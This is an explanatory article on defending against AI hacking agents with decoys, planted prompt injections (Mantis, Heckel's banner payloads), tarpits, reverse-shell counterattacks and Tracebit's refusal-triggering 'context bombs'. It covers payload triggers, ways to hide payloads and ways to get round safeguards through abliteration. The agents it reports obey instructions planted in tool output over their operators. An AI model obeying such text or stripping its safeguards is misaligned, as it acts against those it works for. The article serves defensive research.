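# Defensive deception and prompt injection against attacking AI agents

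## What is an attacking AI agent, and why can its target mislead it?

An attacking AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that plans and carries out the steps of a break-in to a computer system with little or no human input. Its operator is the person or organisation that launches it and sets its objective. The defender is whoever controls the targeted system. Since 2024, researchers have developed defences based on the fact that an agent learns about its target mostly from the target's replies, which the defender controls. The defender can put false services, false files or written instructions into those replies to slow the agent down, send it after worthless targets, halt it or, in some experiments, take control of the machine the agent runs on.

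### One intrusion, round by round

For the Cambridge master's dissertation *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) built an agent simple enough to follow by hand. The operator gives it the network address of a target machine and a one-line request for the contents of two files there. The agent has four tools: a port scanner, a command line, a console for Metasploit (a widely used library of ready-made exploits) and a command to wait for slow output.

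In the first round, the model requests a port scan. It cannot run anything itself, so the scan is run by the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. The harness then adds the result to the model's input. The result lists the open ports, with the name and version that each service reports for itself. In the second round, the model picks the service that looks weakest, such as an old file-sharing service, and searches Metasploit for an exploit that fits. In the third, it launches the exploit and reads the output to check whether it now has a command line on the target. If the attempt failed, it tries another exploit or another service.

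With GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than today's, this plain loop broke into five of nine easy practice machines on all three attempts and never got into three of the others.

The agent learns about the target only through its tools' output, which can mislead it even when nobody has set a trap. Heckel recorded that when a slow exploit stayed silent for a while, the harness passed on a partial reply, which one of the weaker models could take to mean that the exploit had worked. The model then carried on as if it were inside the machine, whatever the later output showed. The agent's working memory also held every earlier thought, action and reply in full, so a false line in the first scan would still be in the model's input twenty rounds later.

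### The loop in notation

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, put the loop into symbols. They split each round into planning, execution and analysis of the response, and they borrow their description of the agent's task from *AutoAttacker* (2024), by Xu and colleagues. A task is a pair: an objective $obj_A$, such as unauthorised access, and an environment $env$, which takes in the systems, networks, routers and firewalls that the agent meets. In round $t$ the agent $A$ chooses an action $a^t$, and the action changes the environment:

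$$A(obj_A,\ env^t,\ t)\ \xrightarrow{\ a^t\ }\ env^{t+1}$$

An attack of $n$ rounds repeats this step $n$ times, with each round starting from the environment the previous one left. The attack ends when the agent reaches the objective or runs out of rounds, time or money.

The defender cannot touch $obj_A$, which the operator fixed beforehand, and cannot touch the model. But the target machine is part of $env$, and the defender owns it. *AutoAttacker* adds a practical detail: an operator will probably run the model on a machine outside the victim's network, so everything the agent observes has to cross that network's border on its way out. Pasquini and colleagues write the defender's intervention as a function applied to the environment before the agent sees it, and name the function after their own system, Mantis:

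$$A(obj_A,\ \text{Mantis}(env^t),\ t)\ \xrightarrow{\ a_D^t\ }\ env^{t+1}$$

The action now carries the subscript $D$ because it serves the defender. In this set-up, the defender does not know which model is attacking, what the attack's goal is, or which real weaknesses the machine has. The last assumption is a large part of the appeal, because a false reply may also protect weaknesses that the defender has not discovered and so cannot repair.

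The notation also helps to distinguish two kinds of trap. In the first, the target reports a server that does not exist, and the agent spends an hour attacking it. The agent is still pursuing its operator's objective, and its reasoning may be sound, but it starts from false premises. In the second, the target's reply contains an instruction and the agent follows it, treating text from $env$ as if it were $obj_A$. Both traps reach the agent by the same route, but the second works only if the model has a particular weakness.

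### Decoys, canaries and injected instructions

A decoy is any fake service, file, path or weakness that a defender places to attract an intruder. A honeypot is a whole system or service used as a decoy. Some honeypots let intruders in and record every command, while others only waste their time. A canary, which much of the literature calls a honeytoken, is a decoy password, key or record whose use raises an alert. Honest users have no reason to touch a decoy, so an alert from one is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than an alert from ordinary traffic.

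Prompt injection means placing text from an untrusted source in a model's input, where the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, someone types the text into the model's own interface, such as a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or a database. A defender has no access to the operator's chat window. As Heckel points out, anything a defender wants to convey to the agent must arrive through the output of the agent's tools, so defensive injection is always indirect. The planted text or file is called the payload.

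The port scan from the first round can already deliver a payload. Many services respond to a connection with a banner, a line or two of text giving their name and version. Heckel wrote a payload into the banner of a honeypot that offered remote login. The scanner copied the banner into its report, and the harness passed the report to the model before the agent had attacked anything.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

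A language model receives the operator's objective, the tool descriptions and the scan results as one long sequence of text, and it runs the same computation over all of it to produce the next words. A harness can label the parts, and developers can train a model to give more weight to text labelled as the operator's. But this training produces only a tendency, which can fail on a cleverly worded input.

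Heckel compares the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Both attacks work because data and instructions are mixed together. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has an equally good remedy for language models, because a model interprets a scan result with the same mechanism it uses to follow an instruction.

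The operator also cannot have the harness discard all of the target's text, because the same banner can contain both a version number that reveals a real weakness and a sentence that plants a false instruction. Reducing each scan to a table of ports and versions would remove many payloads, and Heckel expects such preprocessing to make injection harder. But it would also remove clues the agent needs, and it would not filter out a false version number.

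### What deception does to human attackers

Defenders were deceiving human intruders long before any of this, and two experiments give an idea of how well it works.

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in *The Tularosa Study* (2019), designed what they believed to be the largest experiment of its kind on professionals. They recruited more than 130 red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a client's systems with the client's permission. Each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. There were four groups, which differed in whether 50 decoys were mixed in among the real machines and whether participants read the warning "There may be deception on the network." The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every exploit against them failed.

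Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the records of 123 participants. Two of their measures, as averages per participant:

| Group | Successful exploits, by participants' own reports | Alerts from attempts on real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known exploit |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
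| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly slowed people down, most of all when combined with a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of a warning without decoys. One measure fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but the second barely changed. Some participants who were warned but had no decoys did blame deception that was not there, and one reported losing most of a day to it. Later writers have sometimes claimed more for the warning than the data support. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), for example, cites the study for the claim that awareness alone changes how attackers behave.

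Unwarned participants who met decoys kept repeating exploits that could not work, and they saw 3,015 failure messages, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. In earlier pilot studies, people in this position had doubted their tools and themselves before they doubted the network. Warned participants went looking for the deception and set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for unwarned participants. Everyone who faced decoys triggered an alert before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and this person also mistook several real machines for decoys: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

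All of this happened within a working day on a simulated network, with no penalty for getting caught, whereas real intruders have more time and risk more if they are caught.

Without using a network, *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) showed 47 people (35 security professionals and 12 hacking-competition players) up to 174 short texts of the kind an intruder sees, such as file listings, web server configurations, web response headers and logs of web requests. Participants marked, in order, the lines they would try to exploit and the lines they thought were traps. Some texts were harmless, some held a real weakness, and some held a decoy such as a file named "keys.json". Participants fell for the traps in 37% of their answers and recognised them in 15%. However, they did not favour decoys over other targets. When they marked both a decoy and something else for exploitation,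 they marked the decoy first only 36% of the time.

Kahlhofer and colleagues tested whether decoys protect real weaknesses by showing each participant the same flawed text twice, once unchanged and once with a decoy line added. The decoy reduced participants' likelihood of marking the true weakness by an average of about 22% in relative terms. However, the comparison covered only five decoy techniques, and only two of them, both fake web headers, had a significant effect on their own. Participants also knew that some of the texts contained traps, and they faced no penalty for a wrong mark. The result makes it plausible that decoys draw attention away from real flaws, but I would not assume the 22% figure holds on a live network, let alone when the attacker is software.

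### What changes when the attacker is an agent

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute much of what they saw to frustration, self-doubt and reluctance to abandon a plan after hours of work. It is unclear whether language models have any counterpart to these, so the human results cannot be assumed to apply to them. Some of the behaviour still looks similar. Heckel found that an agent that follows a single line of reasoning and cannot go back on a decision can fixate on one course of action, much as the unwarned red-teamers did.

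A person skims a long scan report and misses most of it, but Cordeiro and colleagues stress that an agent's harness feeds the output straight back into the text from which the model chooses its next action. The output includes text that a person would not see on the same screen, such as a comment in a web page's source code.

Agents are also fast. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, found that their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. An operator who checked every response from the target for traps before the agent acted on it would lose most of that speed.

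The third supposed difference, that agents lack a person's suspicion, is less well supported than it may seem. Cordeiro and colleagues had agents label each target as real, absent or a honeypot, and without special instructions the agents correctly identified only 19% of the honeypots. The professionals in the Tularosa study did poorly too, though the two results are not strictly comparable because the decoys and tasks differed. An operator can also change an agent's instructions far more easily than a person's habits.

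Obedience separates the two more clearly. A red-teamer who finds an order in a login banner can see that it came from the target and will usually ignore it. A model may carry it out. Four groups saw a defence in this and related weaknesses between August and October 2024:

- Heckel, working under Adrian Weller, signed the dissertation on 15 August and proposed "defensive prompt injection", the use of honeypots to feed instructions to attacking agents.
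- Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, submitted on 20 October, set out ways to counter attacks by language models, which they later developed in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* into a set of lures, canaries and endless loops.
- Pasquini and colleagues followed on 28 October, the date that the news site The Stack gives, with Mantis, which plants its instructions once an agent has broken into a decoy.
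- Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, first described their project in October as well: a public honeypot with planted prompts, meant to find out how many AI agents were already among the internet's intruders.

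## How do planted instructions take over an attacking agent?

A planted instruction takes over an agent when the model treats it as the next step of its own attack. Mantis, a system built by Pasquini and colleagues, depends on this. It runs alongside the real services on the machine it protects, and combines a set of decoys with an injection manager that writes the payloads. It worked almost every time against the models of 2024. Those success rates are now out of date because newer models resist the simpler kinds of injection much better, but later traps still use much of the same mechanism.

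### The decoy, the break-in and the reply

The main tests used two decoys. One was an FTP file server that let anyone log in as "anonymous". The other was a web login page with a SQL injection flaw in both fields. The page displayed a database error from the start, because such an error suggests to a hacker that the flaw exists.

Both weaknesses are common in capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into a practice machine to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Public material from these competitions is an important source of hacking knowledge for language models, so Pasquini and colleagues expected agents to try these targets first. They compare the decoys to what the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen called a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated signal that an animal prefers to the real thing. Mantis can strengthen this signal by hiding a remark in the decoy's banner that names the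 flaw. The remark makes the decoy look more promising than the real services without instructing the agent to do anything.

When the agent logs in anonymously or its SQL injection succeeds, the decoy reports an "activation event" to the injection manager. The manager composes a payload, and the decoy adds it to its next reply. The FTP server sends the payload with the message that confirms the login. If the agent does not obey, the server sends another when the agent lists or downloads files. The web decoy puts the payload in the page that appears after the login. If the agent copies out the database instead, the payload is the only content it finds there.

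The payload has two parts. The target instructions describe, in ordinary language, what the defender wants the agent to do. The execution trigger is a phrase that gets the model to act on those instructions, which it might otherwise treat as data.

### Why the payload comes after the break-in

Mantis waits until someone exploits a flaw before sending its payload, although it could send it in reply to the first scan. It waits partly because many people scan networks for innocent reasons, whereas exploiting a flaw shows malicious intent.

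The other reason for waiting is that Pasquini and colleagues observed that agents became easier to steer once they had made some progress. A plausible explanation is that the model's input then contains a plan to get in through this service and a reply showing that the plan worked, but no next step. An instruction that arrives at this point supplies that step. During the first scan, it would have been only one of many leads, alongside every other open port. Pasquini and colleagues give no figures comparing early and late payloads, so it is hard to know how much the timing matters.

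### Why the trigger agrees with the agent

The best-known execution trigger is an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. To follow it, an attacking agent's model would have to drop its operator's objective, which it has been trained to prioritize. Mantis's triggers instead congratulate the agent on having almost compromised the target and present the defender's command as the remaining step, so a model still pursuing its operator's objective has a reason to follow it.

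Pasquini and colleagues report that triggers of this kind worked better than the traditional ones, but again they don't publish success rates for either. Later results at least confirm that the old phrase is weak. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, "ignore previous" injections succeeded 0% to 0.5% of the time on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each scenario did better, but still succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time.

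Mantis's triggers are short because some FTP clients expect only a short string from the server, and generic so that they can work on any model. The researchers wrote a pool of triggers by hand, and the manager picks one at random, which makes it harder for an operator to filter out a fixed phrase. They suggest that a defender could identify the model from its behaviour and generate a trigger for it, but their experiments used only the generic pool.

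### Hiding the payload from people

Mantis hides the payload from people, because anyone who logged in to the decoy and read an order to run a strange command would know at once that something was wrong. Terminals use invisible codes to set the colour and style of text, and Mantis uses one that hides the text. In its web pages, Mantis also puts the payload in a comment, so it stays hidden whether someone opens the page in a browser or fetches it from a command line. The model still receives the whole payload, and Pasquini and colleagues found that the extra codes did not seem to affect the agents' behaviour.

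Hiding the planted instruction from human view protects honest visitors from confusing messages and keeps a human intruder who looks around first from recognising the decoy. An operator watching the agent's terminal would see a normal login, followed by a command with no visible cause. The operator could still find the instruction in the harness's record of what the model received.

### The counterattack

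The defender chooses one of two aims for Mantis beforehand. The more aggressive one is to open a reverse shell, a connection from the attacker's machine to the defender's that lets the defender run commands on the attacker's machine.

Telling the agent outright to open such a connection proved unreliable, because the necessary commands are easy to recognise as malicious and safety training makes a model more likely to refuse or ignore them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore had the payload tell the agent to download a file from the target and run it without inspecting it. The model sees only a request to download and run a file, which is normal during a break-in, and the file can contain anything.

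While the agent reads the payload, the injection manager starts a server that offers the file and a listener that waits for the connection. When a connection arrives, Mantis runs a test command to check that it works. In the experiments, a working connection counted as success. In practice, a person or another program would then use it to gather information about the operator or shut the machine down.

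### The tarpit and the operator's bill

A careful operator may isolate the agent's machine so thoroughly that a defender gains little from a command line on it, and breaking into someone else's computer raises legal and ethical problems. The milder aim is to trap the agent in a tarpit, which keeps it busy on the defender's machine.

Here the payload directs the agent to an FTP server whose fake file system supposedly contains the data it needs. Each time the agent opens a directory, the server generates new subdirectories with names such as "db_backups" and "root_certificates", so the tree never ends. Every listing repeats the hidden instruction to keep looking. FTP suits this well because it offers few commands. An agent with full remote login could search the whole tree at once, but Pasquini and colleagues found that they could prevent this by returning an error for every command except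 those that list or change directories.

In their tests the agents went deeper and deeper and never turned back.

The tarpit can also make each round more expensive. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so the operator pays for everything the harness puts into the model's input. The researchers first tried filling the tarpit with large text files, but an agent had to leave the FTP session to read one, and sometimes it then moved on to something else. Longer directory listings worked better. The server can return thousands of directories at a time, which would make any human suspicious, but the agents carried on.

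How much this costs the operator depends on the harness's memory. As a simplified calculation, suppose that the rest of the prompt has $b$ tokens, each listing has $L$ tokens, and the provider charges $p$ per input token. If the harness sends every earlier listing again in each round, $n$ rounds in the tarpit cost

$$p\left(nb + L\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\right)$$

If each listing is 10,000 tokens and the harness resends all earlier listings every round, ten rounds use 550,000 tokens for the listings alone. If the harness sends only the latest listing, they use 100,000.

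Pasquini and colleagues measured the cost of using GPT-4o over the first ten rounds in the tarpit and found that it also depended on the harness. As the listings grew, the agents made about the same number of requests to the model, but each request cost more. The most expensive agent put the results of its recent actions back into every prompt. Another was cheaper because it summarised them first, and the cheapest cut off its prompt at a fixed length. An operator can therefore limit the cost with a short memory or a spending cap, though an agent that forgets its earlier results may also be worse at breaking in.

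### The 2024 experiment

Pasquini and colleagues tested every attacking agent whose code they could find in public:

- PentestGPTAuto is their own extension of PentestGPT, which proposes the next step of an attack to a human. They added a module that turns each proposal into commands and runs them.
- AutoPenAgent was already fully autonomous and has a scratchpad for notes.
- HackingBuddyGPT was set up for gaining higher privileges on a machine that the attacker can already use, so they adapted it to carry out a whole attack. It ran only on OpenAI's models.

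The main models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three machines that HackTheBox, a training platform for hackers, rates as "very easy". Each had one real weakness in how it checked users' identity. The weakness was in a Windows file share on "Dancing", a Redis database on "Redeemer" and a file-copying service on "Synced". HackTheBox hosts these machines, so the researchers put Mantis on a server in front of them that forwarded the remaining traffic.

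Each setup ran ten times, with attacks limited to 30 rounds. The agent won if it retrieved the flag. The defender won if the agent failed to retrieve the flag and either opened the reverse shell or stayed in the tarpit until the rounds ran out. In some runs neither side won.

Testing on easy machines is a sound choice, though it may seem to favour the defence, because an agent that can get in through a real service within five or six rounds has little time to fall into a trap. The researchers also tried two harder machines, where the agent failed in all ten runs without any defence. With Mantis switched on, the agent went for the decoy every time, but these runs can't show that Mantis prevented a successful attack, since the agent had never succeeded without it.

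Over all the main setups, the defender won about 95% of runs and the agents' success rate fell below 3%. These are the results for PentestGPTAuto with GPT-4o, added up over the three machines:

| Defence | Agent took the flag | Defender won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 30 | – |
| FTP decoy, counterattack | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Web decoy, counterattack | 2 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| FTP decoy, tarpit | 2 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
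| Web decoy, tarpit | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The agent opened the reverse shell after 4.3 rounds on average against the FTP decoy with counterattack. That was fewer than the 4.6 to 10.5 rounds it had needed to take the flag without a defence, depending on the machine.

The zero in the second row is weaker evidence of protection than it looks. Judging by the round counts, a run ended as soon as the shell opened. The shell itself doesn't stop the agent from going back to the real service and taking the flag, so the zero shows protection only if the defender would have used the shell in time. The tarpit results are nearly as good, and they are better evidence because the tarpit succeeded only if the agent stayed away from the real weakness until the rounds ran out.

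It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the planted instructions. The experiment compared Mantis with no defence, but did not test the same decoys without the payload. An attractive decoy alone might have kept the agents busy for several rounds, but it is very unlikely to have done so for 30, and it certainly would not have opened a reverse shell.

Finally, the repetitions varied little. All the agents began with a port scan and then almost always turned to the service that looked weakest. Ten runs of one setup show that this path reliably leads into the trap, but they are weak evidence about an agent that starts differently.

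### How the trap failed

Most failures came from agents that could not exploit the decoy. The web decoy required a correctly formed SQL injection, and agents often got the first attempt wrong. In one run on Dancing, the agent found the web page and tried an injection, which failed. It then turned to the Windows file share, the real weakness, without having received a payload. The FTP decoy needed only an anonymous login, and it failed less often.

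The trap therefore works only on an agent competent enough to break into it. In additional tests of PentestGPTAuto with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, the web decoy with counterattack succeeded in 24 of 30 runs, taking 12 to 15 rounds on average, compared with 29 of 30 runs and about five rounds with GPT-4. Haiku never took the flag in those runs either, so neither side succeeded in the remaining six.

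The tarpit could also fail because it requires the agent to obey in every round, while the counterattack requires it to obey only once. Occasionally, an agent escaped the tarpit.

### Defensive prompt injection in a scan result

Heckel put the payload in the banner of a honeypot that nobody could log in to, so the attacking agent received it with the first port scan, before any break-in. The honeypot was meant to protect a vulnerable machine next to it. Heckel preferred this arrangement because it disrupts the attack as early as possible and exposes the defender to little risk.

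Payloads succeeded when they exploited the agents' readiness to run code from strangers. Heckel remarks that this makes the agents resemble "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who use other people's tools. The agents had ignored earlier payloads, even after software optimised the wording. Some of these imitated the format in which the agent recorded its observations and thoughts, to confuse its reasoning, and others warned it at length that it was acting immorally and illegally.

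The final experiment compared an appeal to stop, a direct instruction to run a command, and a pointer to a fake exploit on a server that the defender controlled. An agent that downloaded and ran the fake exploit gave the defender access to its own machine. Each payload had three trials per model, and three more in which the prompt warned the agent that scan results might contain an injection. The table gives the number of successes out of three:

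| Payload | Llama 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Appeal to stop, agent warned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct command | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct command, agent warned | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fake exploit | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fake exploit, agent warned | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Three trials are too few to rank the models, but in the GPT-4o column, the warning protected the model completely from the direct command and did nothing against the fake exploit. A model that expects injections can recognize a command in a banner as one, but a link to an exploit looks like what the agent was searching for.

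Llama often downloaded the fake exploit and then used its remaining steps to examine it. This did not count as a success for the trap in the experiment, but it might be enough for a defender who only wants to waste the agent's time.

The direct command succeeded in all nine unwarned trials, before the agents had broken into anything. So the models of 2024 could be taken over before the moment of success that Mantis used, at least when nobody had warned them. Heckel's counts cover only whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, not how often the neighbouring machine escaped attack.

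### Do the methods still work on newer models?

Heckel expected progress against prompt injection to weaken the simpler payloads. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injection.

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that comes closest to repeating Mantis on recent models. They ran the current autonomous version of PentestGPT, the tool that Mantis's researchers had extended, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. The targets were 15 web applications with critical, publicly known flaws. Each agent had three tries at each application and up to 200 tool calls per try.

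Without a defence, at least one of the agents' three break-in attempts succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. Wang and colleagues then planted 13 traps from the earlier literature together, including an instruction to abandon the attack and a lure modelled partly on Mantis's counterattack. The number of pairings with a successful break-in was again 29. This measure could miss a small effect, but the agents' logs also suggest that the traps did little. Eight prompted no action, and the other five made an agent take one or two extra steps.

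This counts against static payloads, but it is not a fair test of Mantis. Wang and colleagues put the lure into the web applications as a comment from the start. In Mantis, an agent first breaks into a decoy and then receives an instruction that fits what it has just done, and the designers attributed much of the system's success to those features. The logs lend some support to their explanation, because the agents ignored the planted instructions as irrelevant to the weakness they were investigating. Wang and colleagues were also comparing the earlier traps with a new system of their own.

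In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) waited until the agent had engaged with a decoy. Their trap obtained the agent's secret key in 18.8% of runs, none of them with a Claude model.

Studies of prompt injection against agents doing legitimate work are only indirectly relevant, but they cover many more models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Larger models are not always more resistant. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, about a fifth of attacks succeeded on average, but the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and only 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded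 against every one.

A defender has fewer opportunities than the contestants, who could try again, because a defender does not know when an agent will come or which model it will use. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made injection worked in 2 of 80 scenarios, and one that the attacker could refine over up to 25 queries worked in 6.

Mantis can repeat its payload in every reply. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that repetition helps, but less than it would if each attempt were independent. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 20% of cases. With independent attempts, that figure would have been $1 - 0.969^{15}$, or about 38%. Some situations are apparently much easier to exploit than others, so where one attempt has failed, another will probably fail too.

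Payloads that a skilled person writes for a particular kind of agent can still work. In August 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* reported that servers could hijack AI security tools with each of 14 variants of prompt injection. More recently, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). The user only had to ask the agent to check an outside software library for weaknesses. Text planted in the library then led the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine, which is what Mantis's counterattack does to an operator.

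## Can planted text make an agent refuse to continue?

Planted text can also stop an attacking agent without giving it an order, by triggering the model's own safeguards. Tracebit, a security company that sells canaries, calls such text a context bomb. The defender hides a few lines on a forbidden subject where an intruder is likely to look, such as in a fake password record. When the agent reads them, the model or the company hosting it refuses to continue. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, one such text cut the share of attacks that gained administrator access from 57% to 5%.

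### Why forbidden text stops the agent

Mantis works only if the model mistakes the target's text for the next step of its own attack. A context bomb can stop the model even when it correctly treats the text as data from a hostile server, because the subject alone sets off the safeguard. Training a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources therefore doesn't, by itself, protect an operator from a context bomb.

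Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* distinguishes between safeguards inside and outside the model. Training can build refusal of certain requests into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its responses. The company hosting the model can add classifiers, separate programs that check the model's input and output and can block a message or end the conversation. In an example from the July paper, a DeepSeek agent lists the passwords stored in a cloud account and opens the decoy. The reply is an error message about risky content, and the run ends.

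Once this has happened, the agent rarely recovers. "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing," Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, says in The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*. This is probably because many harnesses resend earlier tool output, so the forbidden text reaches the safeguard in each round, even if the agent has moved on. An operator could delete the text or start a new session, but a new agent exploring the same account might well open the same decoy. Tracebit reports no test of a harness that removes the text and tries again.

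Malware authors used the trick first, against the AI tools that security companies use to inspect suspicious files. Tracebit credits two earlier discoveries by security firms. In 2025, Check Point reported malware containing an instruction to declare the file harmless, which is an ordinary prompt injection. Socket found malicious software packages containing text written to trigger a refusal. If the inspecting model refuses, the package may go unexamined.

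### Choosing the subject

Companies forbid different things, so the same text doesn't stop every model. Anthropic's and Google's models reliably stopped when they encountered references to dangerous biology. The Chinese models, which Tracebit used through Chinese providers, stopped most often when they encountered Chinese text about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, since an agent that has broken in far enough to find the decoy is evidently willing to hack.

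It was harder to find texts that worked in the middle of an attack. A line that triggers a refusal when it is almost the whole prompt usually fails after the agent has taken in tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore built a program that gave agents routine maintenance tasks in a small simulated cloud account, where they would find candidate texts. It discarded most of the candidates and used the best in the main experiment.

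Many of the texts worked better when they included common prompt injection techniques, such as urgent warnings, notes addressed to AI agents, and punctuation that imitates the end of a data field. Context bombs are therefore harder to distinguish from injected commands in practice than in theory. Better resistance to injection might weaken these techniques, while the forbidden subject would remain as effective at making the agent refuse.

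The decoy's text might alarm a person who opened it, so Tracebit writes it in base64, a common encoding that looks like a random string of letters and digits. Models easily recognise and decode base64, and in early tests the encoded texts still worked in about 90% of cases.

### The July 2026 experiment

Tracebit had already found that its canaries reliably detected AI attackers but left defenders little time to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the strongest models took their first critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that a canary gave about eight minutes' warning. The new experiment tested whether the same decoy could also stop the attack.

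The target was an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account with about 300 resources arranged to look like a company's production systems. Tracebit included misconfigurations that opened ten attack paths. The simpler ones involved collecting stored passwords, and the harder ones included overwriting a program's code and editing a permissions policy to become administrator. Each agent began with the keys to a low-privilege account. Its instructions were to act as a red-teamer, explore everything, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible.

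Tracebit scored 152 runs of five models across two conditions. Some runs used an account without decoys. The others used an otherwise identical account with a fake password-store entry containing a context bomb, which the agents did not know about.

Averaged over the models, administrator access fell from 57% of runs to 5%. Full compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting foothold, fell from 36% to 1%, and the share of runs that completed at least one attack path fell from 91% to 15%. For individual models, Tracebit highlights different outcomes:

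| Model | Outcome | Without context bomb | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

The frequency of the worst outcomes fell the most because an agent has to read the planted text before it can refuse. An agent that started elsewhere in the account could complete one or two minor steps before reading it. Gaining administrator access took so much exploration that the agent nearly always opened the decoy along the way.

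The effect is too large to be an accident, but the zero success rates are imprecise because 152 runs across five models and two conditions come to only about 15 per model and condition. If Opus's true success rate with the bomb were $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 15 runs would be $(1-p)^{15}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.18. The data therefore fit a true rate of up to roughly 18%, still far below 93%.

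The experiment also had no condition with an ordinary canary, so it can't fully separate the effect of the forbidden text from that of the decoy itself. An agent that suspected a trap might have become more cautious. Cox reports that, in Tracebit's earlier tests, agents warned about deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. But one unremarkable decoy among 300 resources seems unlikely to have taken the strongest attacker from 93% to zero, so the text very probably caused most of the drop.

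Anthropic had given Tracebit an exemption from its safeguards against hacking, but only for Opus and only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The other models ran in a different harness, OpenCode, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is the better attacker. Tracebit couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its safeguards, and the July experiment included no OpenAI models.

Tracebit now offers context bombs as an option in its product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It has published the texts, which lets others check them but also lets operators filter them out. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) predicts that attackers will adapt quickly to any predictable pattern. Tracebit expects the method to frustrate attackers but not stop them completely.

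### Can the operator switch to a model without safeguards?

Context bombs depend on a model's safeguards, so an operator might get around them by choosing a model with fewer safeguards. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) noted that Tracebit had not tested models stripped of their safeguards. The more hacking ability the operator loses by switching models, the less useful this workaround is.

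Xataka's *El 'prompt injection' ya tiene su propio contraataque* relays one reason to think the method will last. Developers can retrain a model to be less strict about security questions, but they are unlikely to remove political and regulatory limits, because those are deliberate. That may be true, but an operator can sometimes avoid these limits without changing models. Tracebit designed its July texts to set off the checks run by hosting providers. The companies behind GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi have all published weights for some of their models, so someone with enough hardware can run one of these without a provider's checks and, in principle, lose no ability. The model would keep whatever refusals it had learned in training, but the July experiment did not test whether those are enough to stop an attack.

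In September, Tracebit tested a more drastic change called abliteration, which edits a model's weights to make refusals less likely. An operator cannot do this to a closed model such as Claude Opus, because its weights are not available. Criminals are interested in models that refuse less. Tracebit cites a report by the security firm Sophos that a ransomware group promoted an uncensored version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, in leaked chats.

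Tracebit compared Qwen3.8-27B with an abliterated version released by a group called Blackfrost AI. The July texts stopped neither model, so abliteration doesn't explain the failure, and an operator may not need to strip a model's safeguards to get past a context bomb.

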